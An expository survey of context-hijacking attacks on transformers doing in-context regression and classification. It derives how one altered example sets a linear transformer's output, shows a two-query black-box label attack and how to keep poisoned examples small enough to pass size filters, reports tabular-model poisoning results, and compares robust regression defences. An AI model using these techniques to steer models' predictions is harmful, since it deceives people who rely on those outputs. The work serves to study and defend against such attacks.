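# Context hijacking of transformers trained for in-context regression and classification: theory and evidence

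## In-context learning of linear tasks and the attacks studied

Context hijacking means steering a transformer's answer through the examples or statements in its prompt. The transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. Its layers use an operation called attention, which lets each position in a sequence draw on the others. Attention allows a language model to learn a task from its prompt while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. For example, given a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, the model supplies the French. Researchers call this in-context learning. It also creates a vulnerability, since anyone who can write into the prompt can change what the model learns from it.

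It is hard to prove anything about context hijacking in language tasks, because nobody can write "translate into French" as a formula or measure exactly how wrong an answer is. Theorists therefore study it in linear regression and linear classification, where the correct answer is a known number or sign, using transformers simple enough to analyze by hand.

### The synthetic task

Each task has a hidden vector w of d numbers. To build a prompt, the researcher draws w at random, draws inputs x_1, x_2 and so on, each also a vector of d numbers, and labels them using w. In regression the label is y = w·x, the dot product (multiply matching coordinates and add up). In classification it is y = sign(w·x), which is +1 or −1 depending on which side of a flat boundary x lies. Each labelled input is an example. The prompt ends with a query, an unlabelled input whose label the model has to predict.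 Each prompt uses a new w, so memorising old answers is of little use and the model must work from the examples. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, credit Garg and colleagues with starting this line of research in 2022.

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) use a typical set-up in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. They draw every coordinate of w and of the inputs from a standard normal distribution, with d = 20 and n = 40 examples per training prompt. A test prompt may hold a different number of examples, M. The labels have no noise, and twenty examples would be enough to determine the twenty unknowns. A perfect learner would therefore make no error on these prompts, so any error a trained model makes comes from its method.

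The classification studies generate their data differently. In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw w from a distribution that favours one direction, so a trained model can make a reasonable guess before it sees any examples. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) draws the label first, then draws the input from a distribution whose centre flips sign with the label.

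A transformer needs its input as a row of vectors of equal length. The usual packing puts each label underneath its input, one column per example, with a zero where the query's label belongs:

```
E  =  [ x_1   x_2   ...   x_M   x_query ]
      [ y_1   y_2   ...   y_M      0    ]
```

The matrix has d + 1 rows and M + 1 columns, and the model's answer replaces the zero in the bottom right corner. Several papers call a column a "token", so a "single-token attack" in those papers changes one example. Anwar and colleagues also experiment on GPT-2-style transformers, which are standard transformers with the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2, trained from scratch on these synthetic prompts. For these models, they put x and y in separate, alternating columns, so each example takes up two.

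### Attention with and without softmax

A standard attention layer scores each column against every other column by transforming both with learned matrices and taking their dot product. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, giving positive weights that sum to one. The layer then averages the other columns using these weights, transforms the average with another learned matrix, and adds the result to the original column.

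A linear transformer leaves the softmax out and uses the raw scores as weights. With the learned matrices merged into two, P and Q, a single layer computes

f(E) = E + (1/M) · P E (Eᵀ Q E).

Every entry of linear attention's output is a polynomial in the entries of the prompt, which is why theorists can work with it. Unlike softmax weights, linear attention weights can be negative and have no upper bound, which matters a good deal for attacks. For example, making an input vector ten times longer multiplies its score against the query by ten.

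Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, concede that dropping the softmax might look over-simplified. They defend this by citing earlier work in which shallow linear transformers, trained on regression, reproduced several peculiarities of how optimisers behave on real language models. That work gives some reassurance about training but little about robustness, so a proof about linear attention needs a separate experiment before anyone applies it to softmax attention.

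### What the trained model computes

Train one linear layer on the regression prompts and most of P and Q ends up at zero. The part of P that survives reads off the labels, and the part of Q that survives compares inputs. The model's answer to the query is then

ŷ = (1/M) Σ y_i (x_i · W x_query),

where the sum runs over the examples and W is a d × d matrix that training has fixed. In words: compare each example's input with the query, multiply the result by the example's label, and average. An example that points the same way as the query (as W measures it) pushes the answer towards the sign of its own label. An example at right angles to the query contributes nothing.

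This formula is a familiar piece of statistics in disguise. Suppose someone wanted to find w by trial and error. They would start from a guess v and measure its average squared error on the examples, R(v) = (1/2M) Σ (v·x_i − y_i)². The gradient of R lists how steeply the error rises as each coordinate of v goes up:

∇R(v) = (1/M) Σ (v·x_i − y_i) x_i.

Gradient descent normally updates v in many small steps against the gradient, each scaled by a step size η. One step from v = 0 gives v = η · (1/M) Σ y_i x_i. The dot product of this v with the query is exactly the transformer's formula when W is η times the identity matrix. The transformer therefore makes the same prediction as one step of gradient descent, although it never stores v.

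A small example shows when one gradient step is enough. If w = (2, −1) and the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the labels are 1 and 3. The average of y_i x_i is (2, −1), so a single step with η = 1 recovers w exactly. If the first coordinate of each input is doubled, the inputs become (2, 1) and (2, −1), the labels become 3 and 5, and the average becomes (8, −1). The first coordinate is now four times too large because the inputs spread out more in that direction, which makes the error steeper there. No single step size fixes this, since shrinking the 8 to a 2 would also shrink the −1. Preconditioning fixes it by multiplying the gradient by a matrix that shortens the steps in steep directions. Here, the matrix takes a quarter of the step in the first coordinate and a full step in the second. In the transformer's formula, W acts as that matrix.

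Four groups established this result. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, constructed weights that make one linear attention layer perform one step of gradient descent, then trained such layers on regression tasks and found that the learned weights matched, apart from a harmless rescaling. Ahn and colleagues proved that a preconditioned gradient step is the best a one-layer linear transformer can do on normally distributed inputs. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, independently reached the same conclusion for noisy labels and showed that it still holds when the training labels come from a broad family of nonlinear functions. Zhang and colleagues showed that training can also reach this optimum, since gradient flow, an idealised training run with infinitely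 small steps and an unlimited supply of tasks, converges to it from a suitable starting point.

They also give W explicitly. If the inputs have covariance matrix Λ (the table of how much each coordinate varies, and with which others), then

W = [ (1 + 1/n) Λ + (1/n) tr(Λ) I ]⁻¹,

where tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances and I the identity matrix. For long training prompts W approaches Λ⁻¹, which is the correction in the stretched example above. For short ones the extra terms make W smaller, and the model takes a more timid step. Ahn and colleagues compare this to regularisation, the statistician's habit of pulling estimates towards zero when data are scarce.

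With standard normal inputs, W is the identity multiplied by n/(n + d + 1). At n = 40 and d = 20 that factor is about 0.66, so on an untouched prompt the trained model's answer is, on average, about two thirds of the correct value. Ordinary least squares would be exact. Longer test prompts do not remove this error, because Zhang and colleagues show that it falls roughly as 1/M plus 1/n², and the second term stays the same however many examples the test prompt holds. The model at the centre of the theory is therefore a rather crude learner, and some of its weakness under attack may come from this and have little to do with transformers in general.

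The trained model is also sensitive to the scale of its inputs, even without an attacker. If every example input in a test prompt doubles, every label doubles too, since y = w·x. Each product y_i x_i then grows fourfold, and so does the model's answer to an unchanged query. Zhang and colleagues found that the trained model copes well with new labelling rules and unusual queries, but badly with a shift in the distribution of the example inputs. They report that larger nonlinear transformers handle such shifts better.

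Ahn and colleagues show that L layers carry out L preconditioned gradient steps if each layer leaves the inputs unchanged and updates only the bottom row of the matrix. They prove global optimality for two layers under a symmetry condition. For deeper models, they prove only that such solutions are critical points of the training objective, where the gradient is zero. Later claims about depth and robustness rely on this correspondence between layers and gradient steps.

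### What an attacker may change

For one layer, the formula is a plain average with no test for outliers, and Anwar and colleagues use it to prove that altering a single example can set the output to any value. How serious this is depends on what an attacker can do, and assumptions about that differ considerably between the papers.

Anwar and colleagues let the attacker change up to k examples. A feature attack changes only the input x, a label attack changes only the label y, and a joint attack changes both. At d = 20, a label attack controls one number per example, a feature attack controls 20, and a joint attack controls 21. The attacker can make these numbers arbitrarily large.

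In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) study an attacker who can change only the inputs of the last k examples, each by a bounded amount. They describe this attack as more restricted and realistic. Whether it is more realistic probably depends on who checks the prompt. In a table of numbers, an input a hundred times larger than its neighbours is easy to filter out. In text, an attacker who controls one example can write anything in it, so a natural bound is harder to define. Kumano's attacker makes a bounded change to the query and leaves the examples unchanged.

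Whether the examples are correct is separate from how large they are. An altered label in a noiseless regression prompt is false because it no longer equals w·x. Li and colleagues forbid false labels. Their attacker fills the prompt with copies of one correctly labeled example whose label is the opposite of the query's. The example lies almost exactly on the classification boundary, as near to the query as possible.

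| Work | What the attacker controls | Limit | Aim | Are the examples correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | inputs, labels or both, in up to k examples | none on size | one chosen output | generally not |
| Fu and Wang | inputs of the last k examples | bounded change to each | a large error | slightly off |
| Li and colleagues | all the examples | labels must be true | the wrong class | yes |
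| Kumano | the query | bounded change | the wrong class | yes |

Attackers also differ in what they know. Computing the exact attack on a linear transformer requires the model's weights, the other examples and the query. Li and colleagues' attacker needs the query and the true boundary, but not the weights. In *BAM-ICL*, a study of attacks on language models, the attacker can alter examples only to a limited extent and must influence a range of later queries, which is harder than influencing one query known in advance.

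### Measuring success

How an attack's success is measured depends on the attack's aim. For regression, Anwar and colleagues use two measures. Targeted attack error is the mean squared distance between the model's output and y_bad, the output the attacker wants, so a low value means the attack worked. Ground-truth error is the mean squared distance between the output and the correct answer, w·x_query. An attack that pushes the output far from the correct answer in a random direction makes both errors high, because it damages the prediction without bringing it close to y_bad, and so does not count as hijacking.

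The choice of y_bad matters as well, since a target close to the truth is easy to hit. Anwar and colleagues set

y_bad = (1 − α) w·x_query + α w_⊥·x_query,

where w_⊥ is a random vector at right angles to w. At α = 0 the attacker is asking for the correct answer. At α = 1, the setting in most of their tests, the target is what the right answer would have been under an unrelated task. In classification there are only two possible answers, so forcing an error and forcing a chosen output amount to the same thing, and the measure is a plain error rate. Kumano counts a query as an error if any permitted change to it would produce the wrong sign.

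### Hijacking, jailbreaking and a word with two meanings

A jailbreak, the better-known kind of prompt attack, gets a language model past its safety training so that it answers a request it should refuse. Anwar and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from hijacks by the attacker's goal. A jailbreak succeeds if it draws out any unsafe response, while a hijack has to produce the specific output the attacker chose, which may be harmless. If that output is unsafe, the attack is both. The distinction is less clear in practice, because some jailbreaks are also targeted. In Fu and Wang's formal definition of a common kind of jailbreak, the attacker searches for a suffix that makes one particular harmful reply more likely. The two still differ in that a jailbreak needs a safety rule to break, and a transformer trained on linear regression has none.

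"Hijacking" has two easily confused meanings. In one line of research, it means altering the examples to force a chosen output, which could be called "targeted hijacking". Qiang, Zhou and Zhu (2023) used the word this way for attacks on language models in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, and Anwar and colleagues adopted it for regression.

The other line of work began with *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* by Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), which coined "context hijacking" for changing a model's answer without stating anything false. Asked to complete a sentence about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, the language model GPT-2 answers "Paris". If the prompt begins with the true statement "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago", it answers "Chicago". This is not strictly in-context learning from labelled examples, because the fact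 is stored in the model's weights and the added sentence only disrupts its recall. Li and colleagues turned the idea into a classification task in which all the labelled examples are correct, and this is how they distinguish their attack from that of Anwar and colleagues.

The literature does not always distinguish the two attacks. Kumano's survey of related work lists both Anwar and colleagues and Li and colleagues under "context hijacking" without mentioning the difference. The difference matters because a filter that removed every false example would stop most targeted hijacking in the regression task but have no effect on hijacking by correct examples.

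## How one example sets the output of a one-layer linear transformer

Anwar and colleagues prove that one altered example can set the model's output. The model averages terms of the form y_i (x_i · W x_query), and their proof relies on these terms having no size limit, so that a single very large term can outweigh all the others.

### The theorem

Take a prompt with M examples, a query drawn from the standard normal distribution, and any number y_bad. The attacker picks one example, in any position, and replaces it with a new pair (x_adv, y_adv). The theorem, which Anwar and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, has two parts:

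1. If x_adv is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, some label y_adv makes the model output exactly y_bad.
2. If y_adv is any label other than zero, some input x_adv does the same.

Both hold with probability 1. The attack fails for some combinations of input and query, but random normal draws produce one with probability 0.

The theorem covers models trained by gradient flow on an unlimited supply of regression tasks, starting from weights that Zhang and colleagues specify. P starts at zero except for its bottom right entry, which is a positive number σ. Q starts at zero except for its top left d × d block, which is σ times a matrix whose squared entries sum to one. A suitable matrix can be made by multiplying a random matrix by its own transpose and rescaling the result. σ must also be small, below about 0.54 when d = 20 and n = 40.

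The theorem applies at any point in training, including before the first step, when W is more or less arbitrary and the predictions are poor. One example controls the predictions as completely then as it does after training, so training does not create the weakness. It is present whenever the model adds up terms of unlimited size. Anwar and colleagues attribute it to the algorithm the model learns, a single gradient step, which generalises well but cannot identify and remove outliers. That describes the trained model fairly, but it does not explain why the untrained model has the same weakness.

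### The proof

For arbitrary P and Q, the model's output also contains terms that multiply inputs by inputs and labels by labels, and the attacker would have to deal with all of them at once. Each of these extra terms has a factor from the parts of P and Q that start at zero. Zhang and colleagues show that those parts stay at zero during training, because a hidden vector w and its opposite −w are equally likely and their effects on those entries cancel in the average over all tasks. The formula above therefore holds throughout training, though W changes.

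The attack also requires W to be nonzero, since a model with W = 0 outputs zero for every prompt. Zhang and colleagues rule out W = 0 using the loss, the average squared error that training reduces. If σ is small enough, the model starts with a slightly lower loss than a model that always outputs zero. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so W cannot become zero during training.

The rest is rearrangement. Setting the model's output equal to y_bad and moving the untouched examples to the other side gives

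y_adv (x_adv · W x_query) = M y_bad − Σ y_i (x_i · W x_query),

where the sum runs over the M − 1 untouched examples. Once the attacker has chosen a target, the right-hand side is a fixed number. Call it T. In a label attack, the input x_adv is given and the attacker solves for the label:

y_adv = T / (x_adv · W x_query).

In a feature attack, the label is given and the attacker solves for the input:

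x_adv = T / (y_adv ‖W x_query‖²) · W x_query,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The label attack fails only if x_adv is exactly at right angles to W x_query, and the feature attack only if W x_query is zero. These are the unlucky cases that have zero probability. When d is greater than one, the feature attack has many other solutions, because only the dot product of x_adv with W x_query matters. The solution above is the shortest.

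Real training uses a finite number of tasks, so the entries that should stay at zero drift slightly, and the output then contains a small multiple of y_adv². A quadratic has either a maximum or a minimum, so a label attack might in principle be unable to reach some extreme targets. This does not seem to matter in practice. Anwar and colleagues trained one-layer linear transformers with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, for two million steps of 1,024 prompts each, and attacked them using the two formulas. The targeted attack error, averaged over 1,000 prompts and three training runs, was close to zero for every kind of target they tried.

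### A prompt with four examples

A small case makes the formulas concrete. Let d = 2, W = I and w = (2, 1), and let the query be (1, 1), so that the correct answer is 3. The prompt has four correctly labelled examples:

| Input | Label | Input · query | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 9, so the model outputs 9/4 = 2.25. This is less than 3 because one gradient step is only approximate.

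Suppose the attacker wants the output to be −10 and can change only the first example. The four contributions must sum to −40. The other three examples contribute 7, so the first must contribute −47. Its input has a dot product of 1 with the query, so a label attack changes the label from 2 to −47. A feature attack keeps the label at 2 and needs an input whose dot product with the query is −23.5. The shortest such input is (−11.75, −11.75).

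How large the change has to be depends on the example. The third example points the same way as the query and has twice the weight, so a label of −21.5 is enough. The fourth is at right angles to the query, so changing its label has no effect. The theorem excludes such cases because they have zero probability, and this one arises only because the inputs here are round numbers. A feature attack on the fourth example still works if it changes the input to (24.5, 24.5).

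Two details of the set-up slightly change the label the attacker needs. W = I is the limit for very long training prompts. A model trained on prompts of 40 examples in two dimensions has W = (40/43) I, and the first label would then have to be −50. If the attacker can add an example but not overwrite one, there are five terms instead of four, and with W = I a new example at (1, 0) would need a label of −59.

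### Replacing the whole function

The theorem concerns one query that the attacker knows in advance. The formula allows more than that, although Anwar and colleagues do not spell it out, and the argument that follows is derived here. For a given set of examples, the model answers every query q with the same linear function, which has d coefficients. The input of one example has d coordinates. By choosing them all, the attacker can therefore set all d coefficients at once. To make the model answer v · q to every query q, for any chosen vector v, the attacker keeps a nonzero label y_adv and sets

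x_adv = (M W⁻¹ v − Σ y_i x_i) / y_adv,

where the sum again runs over the untouched examples. The query does not appear anywhere in this expression, so the attacker does not need to know it.

In the four-example prompt, the untouched examples have Σ y_i x_i = (4, 3). To make the model behave as if w were (−2, −1), the negative of its true value, the attacker can keep the first label at 2 and set the first input to (−6, −3.5). The average of y_i x_i is then (−2, −1), and the model's output for every query has the correct magnitude but the wrong sign. This takes a smaller change to the input than forcing an output of −10 on a single query did.

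The expression contains the inverse of W, so W must be invertible. The fully trained W is invertible. With standard normal inputs, Zhang and colleagues' equations for how the weights evolve also imply that W is invertible at every moment after the start of training.

A label attack on one example cannot do this, since it controls only one number. Before the attack, the model in the small case answers queries as if w were (1.5, 0.75). Setting the first label to −47 changes this to (−10.75, 0.75). The model now outputs −10 for the query (1, 1) but still outputs 0.75 for (0, 1). The attack changes w in only one direction, so its effect depends on the query. To replace the whole function by changing only labels, the attacker would have to alter d examples with linearly independent inputs.

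### What the attacker must know

To use the formulas directly, an attacker needs W, the untouched examples and, for an attack on one answer, the query. In practice an attacker can succeed with less information.

An attacker can most easily do without access to W. With standard normal inputs, W depends only on n and d, so anyone who knows how the model was trained can calculate it. In their experiment, Anwar and colleagues computed the attacks from the W that gradient flow would reach in unlimited time, and those attacks worked on models trained by ordinary means.

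The attacker needs little information about the other examples either, since only their sum enters the formula. If the attacker ignores them, the output misses the target by a fixed amount, whatever the target is. In the small case, an attacker who assumes that the other three examples contribute nothing and sets the first label to −40 gets an output of −8.25, a miss of 1.75. The miss would also be 1.75 for a target of −1,000, where it would hardly matter.

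An attacker who can run the model on the prompt and see its output can find the exact label needed for a target output in two runs, without seeing the weights, the query or the other examples. Two runs are enough because the output is a straight-line function of the altered label. With the first label at 2 the model outputs 2.25, and with the label at 0 it outputs 1.75. Raising the label by 1 therefore raises the output by 0.25, so an output of −10 requires a label of −47.

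### How ordinary the altered example looks

Anwar and colleagues point out that the attacker can choose the pair so that either x_adv or y_adv is "in-distribution", meaning it comes from the same distribution as the rest of the data. But in a label attack only the input is sure to look normal, because the equation determines the label, and in a feature attack the label looks normal but the input may not. In the small case, the honest labels lie between −1 and 3, so a label of −47 would be obvious to anyone who looked.

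In the usual experimental setting of 20 dimensions and 40 examples per prompt, labels have a standard deviation of about 4.5. Suppose the target is the answer that would be correct under an unrelated task, and so is an ordinary value. A back-of-envelope calculation from the formulas then suggests that half of all label attacks on a randomly chosen example need a label beyond about ±80, which is 17 or 18 standard deviations from the mean. A simple range check would catch nearly all of these.

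Feature attacks are harder to spot because the attacker can point the new input along the query, whereas a random input in 20 dimensions is usually nearly perpendicular to it. By the same calculation, the typical feature attack needs an input about four times the usual length.

Joint attacks are the most worrying, because the attacker can split the excess between the input and the label. For about half of the targets, a label of 9 and an input of length 5.9 are enough. That label is two standard deviations from zero, and about one in 40 unaltered inputs is at least that long, so a filter based only on size would be unlikely to reject either. The theorem guarantees only that one of them can look ordinary, but at this prompt length an attacker can often make both look nearly ordinary.

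The pair would still be false, and solving for w from the 39 clean examples would show that it does not fit. A one-layer linear transformer does not make this check. Ordinary least squares does not discard outliers either, and Anwar and colleagues note that it has similar problems.

### Limits on size

The most direct objection to the theorem is that real attackers cannot use arbitrarily large numbers. Fu, Ding and colleagues (*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, 2025) criticise Anwar and colleagues for letting the attacker move examples anywhere in "the entire real space", when a real adversarial prompt must be made from a limited set of tokens or characters. Like Fu and Wang, they let the attacker make only bounded changes to the inputs of the last examples.

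How much a limit helps follows from the formula. This bound, too, is derived here. Suppose every input has length at most X and every label has size at most Y. Each example then contributes at most XY‖W x_query‖ to the sum, in either direction. Replacing k examples changes the output by at most

(2k / M) · X · Y · ‖W x_query‖.

For fixed limits, the attacker's influence is at most of order k/M, the fraction of the prompt under attack.

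In the four-example prompt, suppose no input may be longer than (1, 1) and no label larger than 3 in size. Altering one example can then change the output by at most 3. The attacker can achieve this by changing the third label from 3 to −3, which lowers the output from 2.25 to −0.75, but cannot reach the target of −10. Under Fu and colleagues' tighter rule, if the attacker could move all four inputs by a distance of 1 but could not change the labels, the output would fall no lower than about −0.22.

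The bound supports Fu and colleagues' criticism only for long prompts. At 40 examples, the joint attack can still reach about half of the targets with one pair of fairly ordinary size. At 400 examples, the same pair would move the output only a tenth as far. Longer prompts do not tighten the bound against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the prompt, because k then grows with M. Anwar and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the prompt length for GPT-2-style transformers.

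The bound also depends on how the linear model weighs its examples. An example's weight depends only on its own input and the query, and the model divides by M however relevant the other examples are. Softmax attention doesn't divide by M, and it can put a large share of its weight on one example, however long the prompt. Softmax weights sum to one, so a single attention average stays bounded when the labels are bounded, but one well-placed example may be able to dominate it.

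*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) suggests that this happens in models in practical use. Alparslan tested two transformers, TabICL and TabPFN, that predict the label of a table row from labelled rows in their context. The test used 30 public datasets with two possible labels and contexts of up to 2,400 rows. Alparslan overwrote one randomly chosen context row with an exact copy of the query row, but with the wrong label. This reversed on average 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed almost all of them. Copies with the true label reversed only one prediction in the whole study, so the reversals came from the false label rather than the duplication.

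Each of these rows had the features of a real row and one of the two permitted labels, so nothing in it was extreme. If influence were limited to the order of k/M, one such row among hundreds or thousands should have made little difference. That is roughly what happened to logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, which changed only 1.8% of its correct predictions when Alparslan trained it on the same altered data.

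TabPFN makes its final prediction by a softmax-weighted vote over the labelled rows. When a single copy reversed the prediction, it held 31% of the vote on average. The copy also increased the weight on unaltered rows that happened to carry the wrong label, whose share of the vote rose from 11% to 45%. Predictions for other rows in the same tables hardly changed, whereas in a one-layer linear transformer an altered example shifts the answer to almost every query.

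Alparslan's attacker does not need access to the model's weights or predictions, but does need to know the query's features in advance. Alparslan acknowledges that the attack is also easy to detect, because checking the context for copies of the query before each prediction would reveal it.

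## How far one example can move other regression methods

One altered example can steer a one-layer linear transformer's prediction because the model averages its examples without checking them. Ordinary regression has a similar weakness, so the problem may be partly due to the rule the transformer learns rather than the transformer itself.

### Breakdown point and leverage

Statisticians measure this kind of weakness by the breakdown point. If an attacker can replace some of the M examples used to estimate w with anything, the breakdown point is the smallest fraction of replaced examples that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. *Robust Linear Regression* (Yu, Yao and Bai, 2014) gives a breakdown point of 1/M for least squares, the standard method, which picks the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples. This is the lowest possible value, and the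 one-layer linear transformer has the same breakdown point.

An example's leverage measures how far its input lies from the other inputs. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) calls an example with an ordinary input and a wrong label a vertical outlier, and one with an unusual input and a label that breaks the pattern a bad leverage point. A label attack produces vertical outliers, while a feature attack tends to produce bad leverage points. Least squares responds very differently to these two kinds of outlier.

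### Least squares

Suppose least squares has already fitted ŵ to the untouched examples. Let A be the sum of x xᵀ over those examples, a d × d matrix that records how much they cover each direction. Adding one more example (x, y) changes the fit to

ŵ_new = ŵ + A⁻¹x (y − x·ŵ) / (1 + x·A⁻¹x).

The term y − x·ŵ is how much the new label differs from the old fit's prediction. The term x·A⁻¹x measures leverage and is large when x points in a direction the other examples barely cover.

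The label y appears only in the numerator, so the prediction changes linearly with it. A label attack can therefore reach any target unless A⁻¹x is perpendicular to the query. On the four-example prompt used earlier, where w = (2, 1) and the query is (1, 1), least squares gives the correct answer of 3. If the attacker sets the first label to y, the prediction becomes 3 + (y − 2)/3, so a label of −37 forces −10. The linear transformer required a label of −47, so least squares is slightly easier to hijack in this example, even though it is the better learner.

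A feature attack keeps the label, and the input then appears in the denominator as well as the numerator. A very long input with an ordinary label implies that w is close to zero in that input's direction. Least squares accepts this, but the damage stops there. If A is invertible, the prediction for a query q can only lie between the two values

½ [ q·ŵ ± √( (q·A⁻¹q)(ŵ·Aŵ + y²) ) ].

This range is derived here. Setting u = A^(−1/2)x and scaling (u, 1) to a unit vector z turns the change in the prediction into a product (a·z)(b·z), where a = (A^(−1/2)q, 0) and b = (−A^(1/2)ŵ, y). Over all unit vectors z, such a product ranges from ½(a·b − ‖a‖‖b‖) to ½(a·b + ‖a‖‖b‖).

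In the four-example prompt, with the first label kept at 2, the prediction can range only from about −0.27 to about 3.27, so it cannot be −10. The lowest value requires an input of about (−4.12, −3.62).

This limit gives less protection than it seems to. With 20 dimensions and 40 examples, the formula typically lets the attacker move the prediction anywhere within about 15 of half the correct answer. Ordinary answers have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so one feature attack can reach nearly any ordinary target. Longer prompts narrow this margin only to about 10, although the size of the input needed for a given effect grows roughly as √M. If the untouched examples do not cover every direction, A has no inverse and the limit disappears. For example, a label of 2 on an input of length 0.001 in an uncovered direction implies a coefficient of 2,000 in that direction.

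The breakdown point only measures whether an attacker can push the estimate to infinity. It doesn't measure whether an attacker can produce a wrong answer that looks ordinary, which is what a hijacker usually wants.

Anwar and colleagues attacked least squares numerically and found that changing one label worked much less well than changing one input. A label that would reach the target exists, but they searched for the altered values with 1,000 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01. According to the formula, a typical label in their setting has so little weight that, by a rough calculation, this search closes less than half of the gap to the target.

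Bad leverage points are also hard to spot after fitting. Hubert and colleagues warn that the most harmful outliers can pull the fit so close to themselves that they no longer stand out. The worst feature attack in the four-example prompt does this. The altered example misses the original fit by 13.9 but the new fit by only 1.0, whereas the unaltered example at (1, 1) now misses by 3.3. A filter that fitted least squares and deleted the worst-fitting example would delete an unaltered one.

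### More gradient steps

A linear transformer with L layers can run L steps of gradient descent, which brings it closer to least squares. Extra steps do not remove the weakness to label attacks. Each step from v to the next estimate has the form

v_next = v − Γ (S v − b),

where S is the average of x_i x_iᵀ, b is the average of y_i x_i, and Γ is the step size or preconditioning matrix. The labels enter only through b, and only to the first power. If v is linear in the labels before a step, it is linear in them afterwards, and the starting point v = 0 is trivially so. After any number of steps, the prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs and the query. One label with a nonzero weight can set the prediction to anything.

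With a step size of 1, the four-example prompt gives:

| Gradient steps | Prediction before the attack | First label that forces −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | −47 |
| 2 | 2.81 | −39 |
| 3 | 2.95 | −37.5 |
| unlimited | 3 | −37 |

The attack gets cheaper with depth because each step gives the labels more weight.

A second step can also reduce the size of the input needed for a feature attack. With one step, an attacker who keeps the label at 2 needs an input of (−11.75, −11.75) to force a prediction of −10. With two steps, (2.7, 2.7) is enough. After the first step, the model predicts about 12 for this example instead of 2, and the second step overcorrects because the long input makes the error surface steep. The limit that protects full least squares does not apply to a fixed number of steps of fixed size. A trained model might learn smaller steps than these, in which case the attack would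 need a larger input but would still be possible.

Anwar and colleagues cite work by Vladymyrov and colleagues in which linear transformers learned iterative algorithms other than plain gradient descent on tasks with varying noise levels. In such algorithms, labels may enter the prediction as squares or higher powers. But without softmax or another nonlinear component, the prediction is still a polynomial in every entry of the prompt. A polynomial in one variable is unbounded unless it is constant, so at any depth, a label either has no effect on a linear transformer's prediction or can push it without limit in at least one direction. Limiting an example's influence while still learning from it requires an operation that linear transformers lack.

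### Capping an example's pull

Robust regression offers several such operations. One caps the residual, the difference between an example's label and its fitted value. Least squares chooses w so that the residuals, each multiplied by its input, sum to zero. Huber regression applies the same condition after capping each residual to between −c and c. This is equivalent to minimising a loss that is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. Yu and colleagues quote a recommended c of 1.345 times the standard deviation of the noise, which keeps about 95% of the precision of least squares when the data are clean and the noise is normal.

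A cap of 1.345 works well against a label attack on the four-example prompt. Once the first example's residual exceeds the cap, making its label more extreme has no further effect, and the prediction cannot fall below about 2.33. But the cap limits only the residual, not the input that multiplies it. If the attacker can also change the first input, setting it to (3, 0) with a label of about −33.9 makes the prediction exactly −10. The longer input gives the altered example enough influence to outweigh the capped influence of the unaltered examples.

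For this reason, Yu and colleagues give Huber regression a breakdown point of 1/M, no better than least squares. *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (2026) restates the general result that losses whose derivative never decreases have a breakdown point of zero in the limit of many examples. Tukey's biweight loss avoids this because its derivative returns to zero for large residuals, so a sufficiently distant example has no influence on the fit. However, this loss is not convex, so it can have several local minima, and a bad starting point may lead to the wrong one.

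*Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) shows a further problem with convex losses, which arises even when the attacker can alter only labels, at randomly chosen positions. The paper constructs data in which most inputs are small and a few are large. Altered labels on the small inputs tilt the fit slightly, which causes large errors on the large ones. For a corrupted fraction ε, noise σ and correct answers of size up to R, fitting with any convex loss can give a squared error of order ε³Rσ. The paper also gives an algorithm whose error, with enough data, does not depend on R.

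### Trimming

A method can also drop suspicious examples instead of capping them. Least trimmed squares finds the h examples that a single linear rule fits best and ignores the rest. With h = 3, it gives the correct answer of 3 on the four-example prompt however the attacker changes one example, because the three honest examples fit w = (2, 1) perfectly and no set of three containing a false example fits as well.

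*New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022) gives the estimator's best breakdown point as (⌊(M − d)/2⌋ + 1)/M for M examples in d dimensions, where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. This is the highest possible for any method whose estimate shifts by v when v·x is added to every label. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, it is 11/40.

Counting the examples that each rule fits shows why the limit is 11 for noiseless data. A false rule can agree with the true one on 19 honest examples, because for any 19 inputs in 20 dimensions, some direction is at right angles to all of them. With 10 false examples in the prompt, the false rule fits 29 examples and the true rule fits 30. With 11, the false rule fits 30 and the true rule fits 29. One altered example is therefore well below the limit at this prompt length.

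Trimming throws away useful information when the data are clean but noisy. Yu and colleagues put its precision in that case at only about 8% of that of least squares, and they note that statisticians mainly use it as a starting point for more precise methods.

Tolerating many altered examples at once can also take a lot of computation. Finding the best 30 of 40 examples by brute force means checking about 850 million subsets. If only one example is altered, leaving out each example in turn requires just 40 fits.

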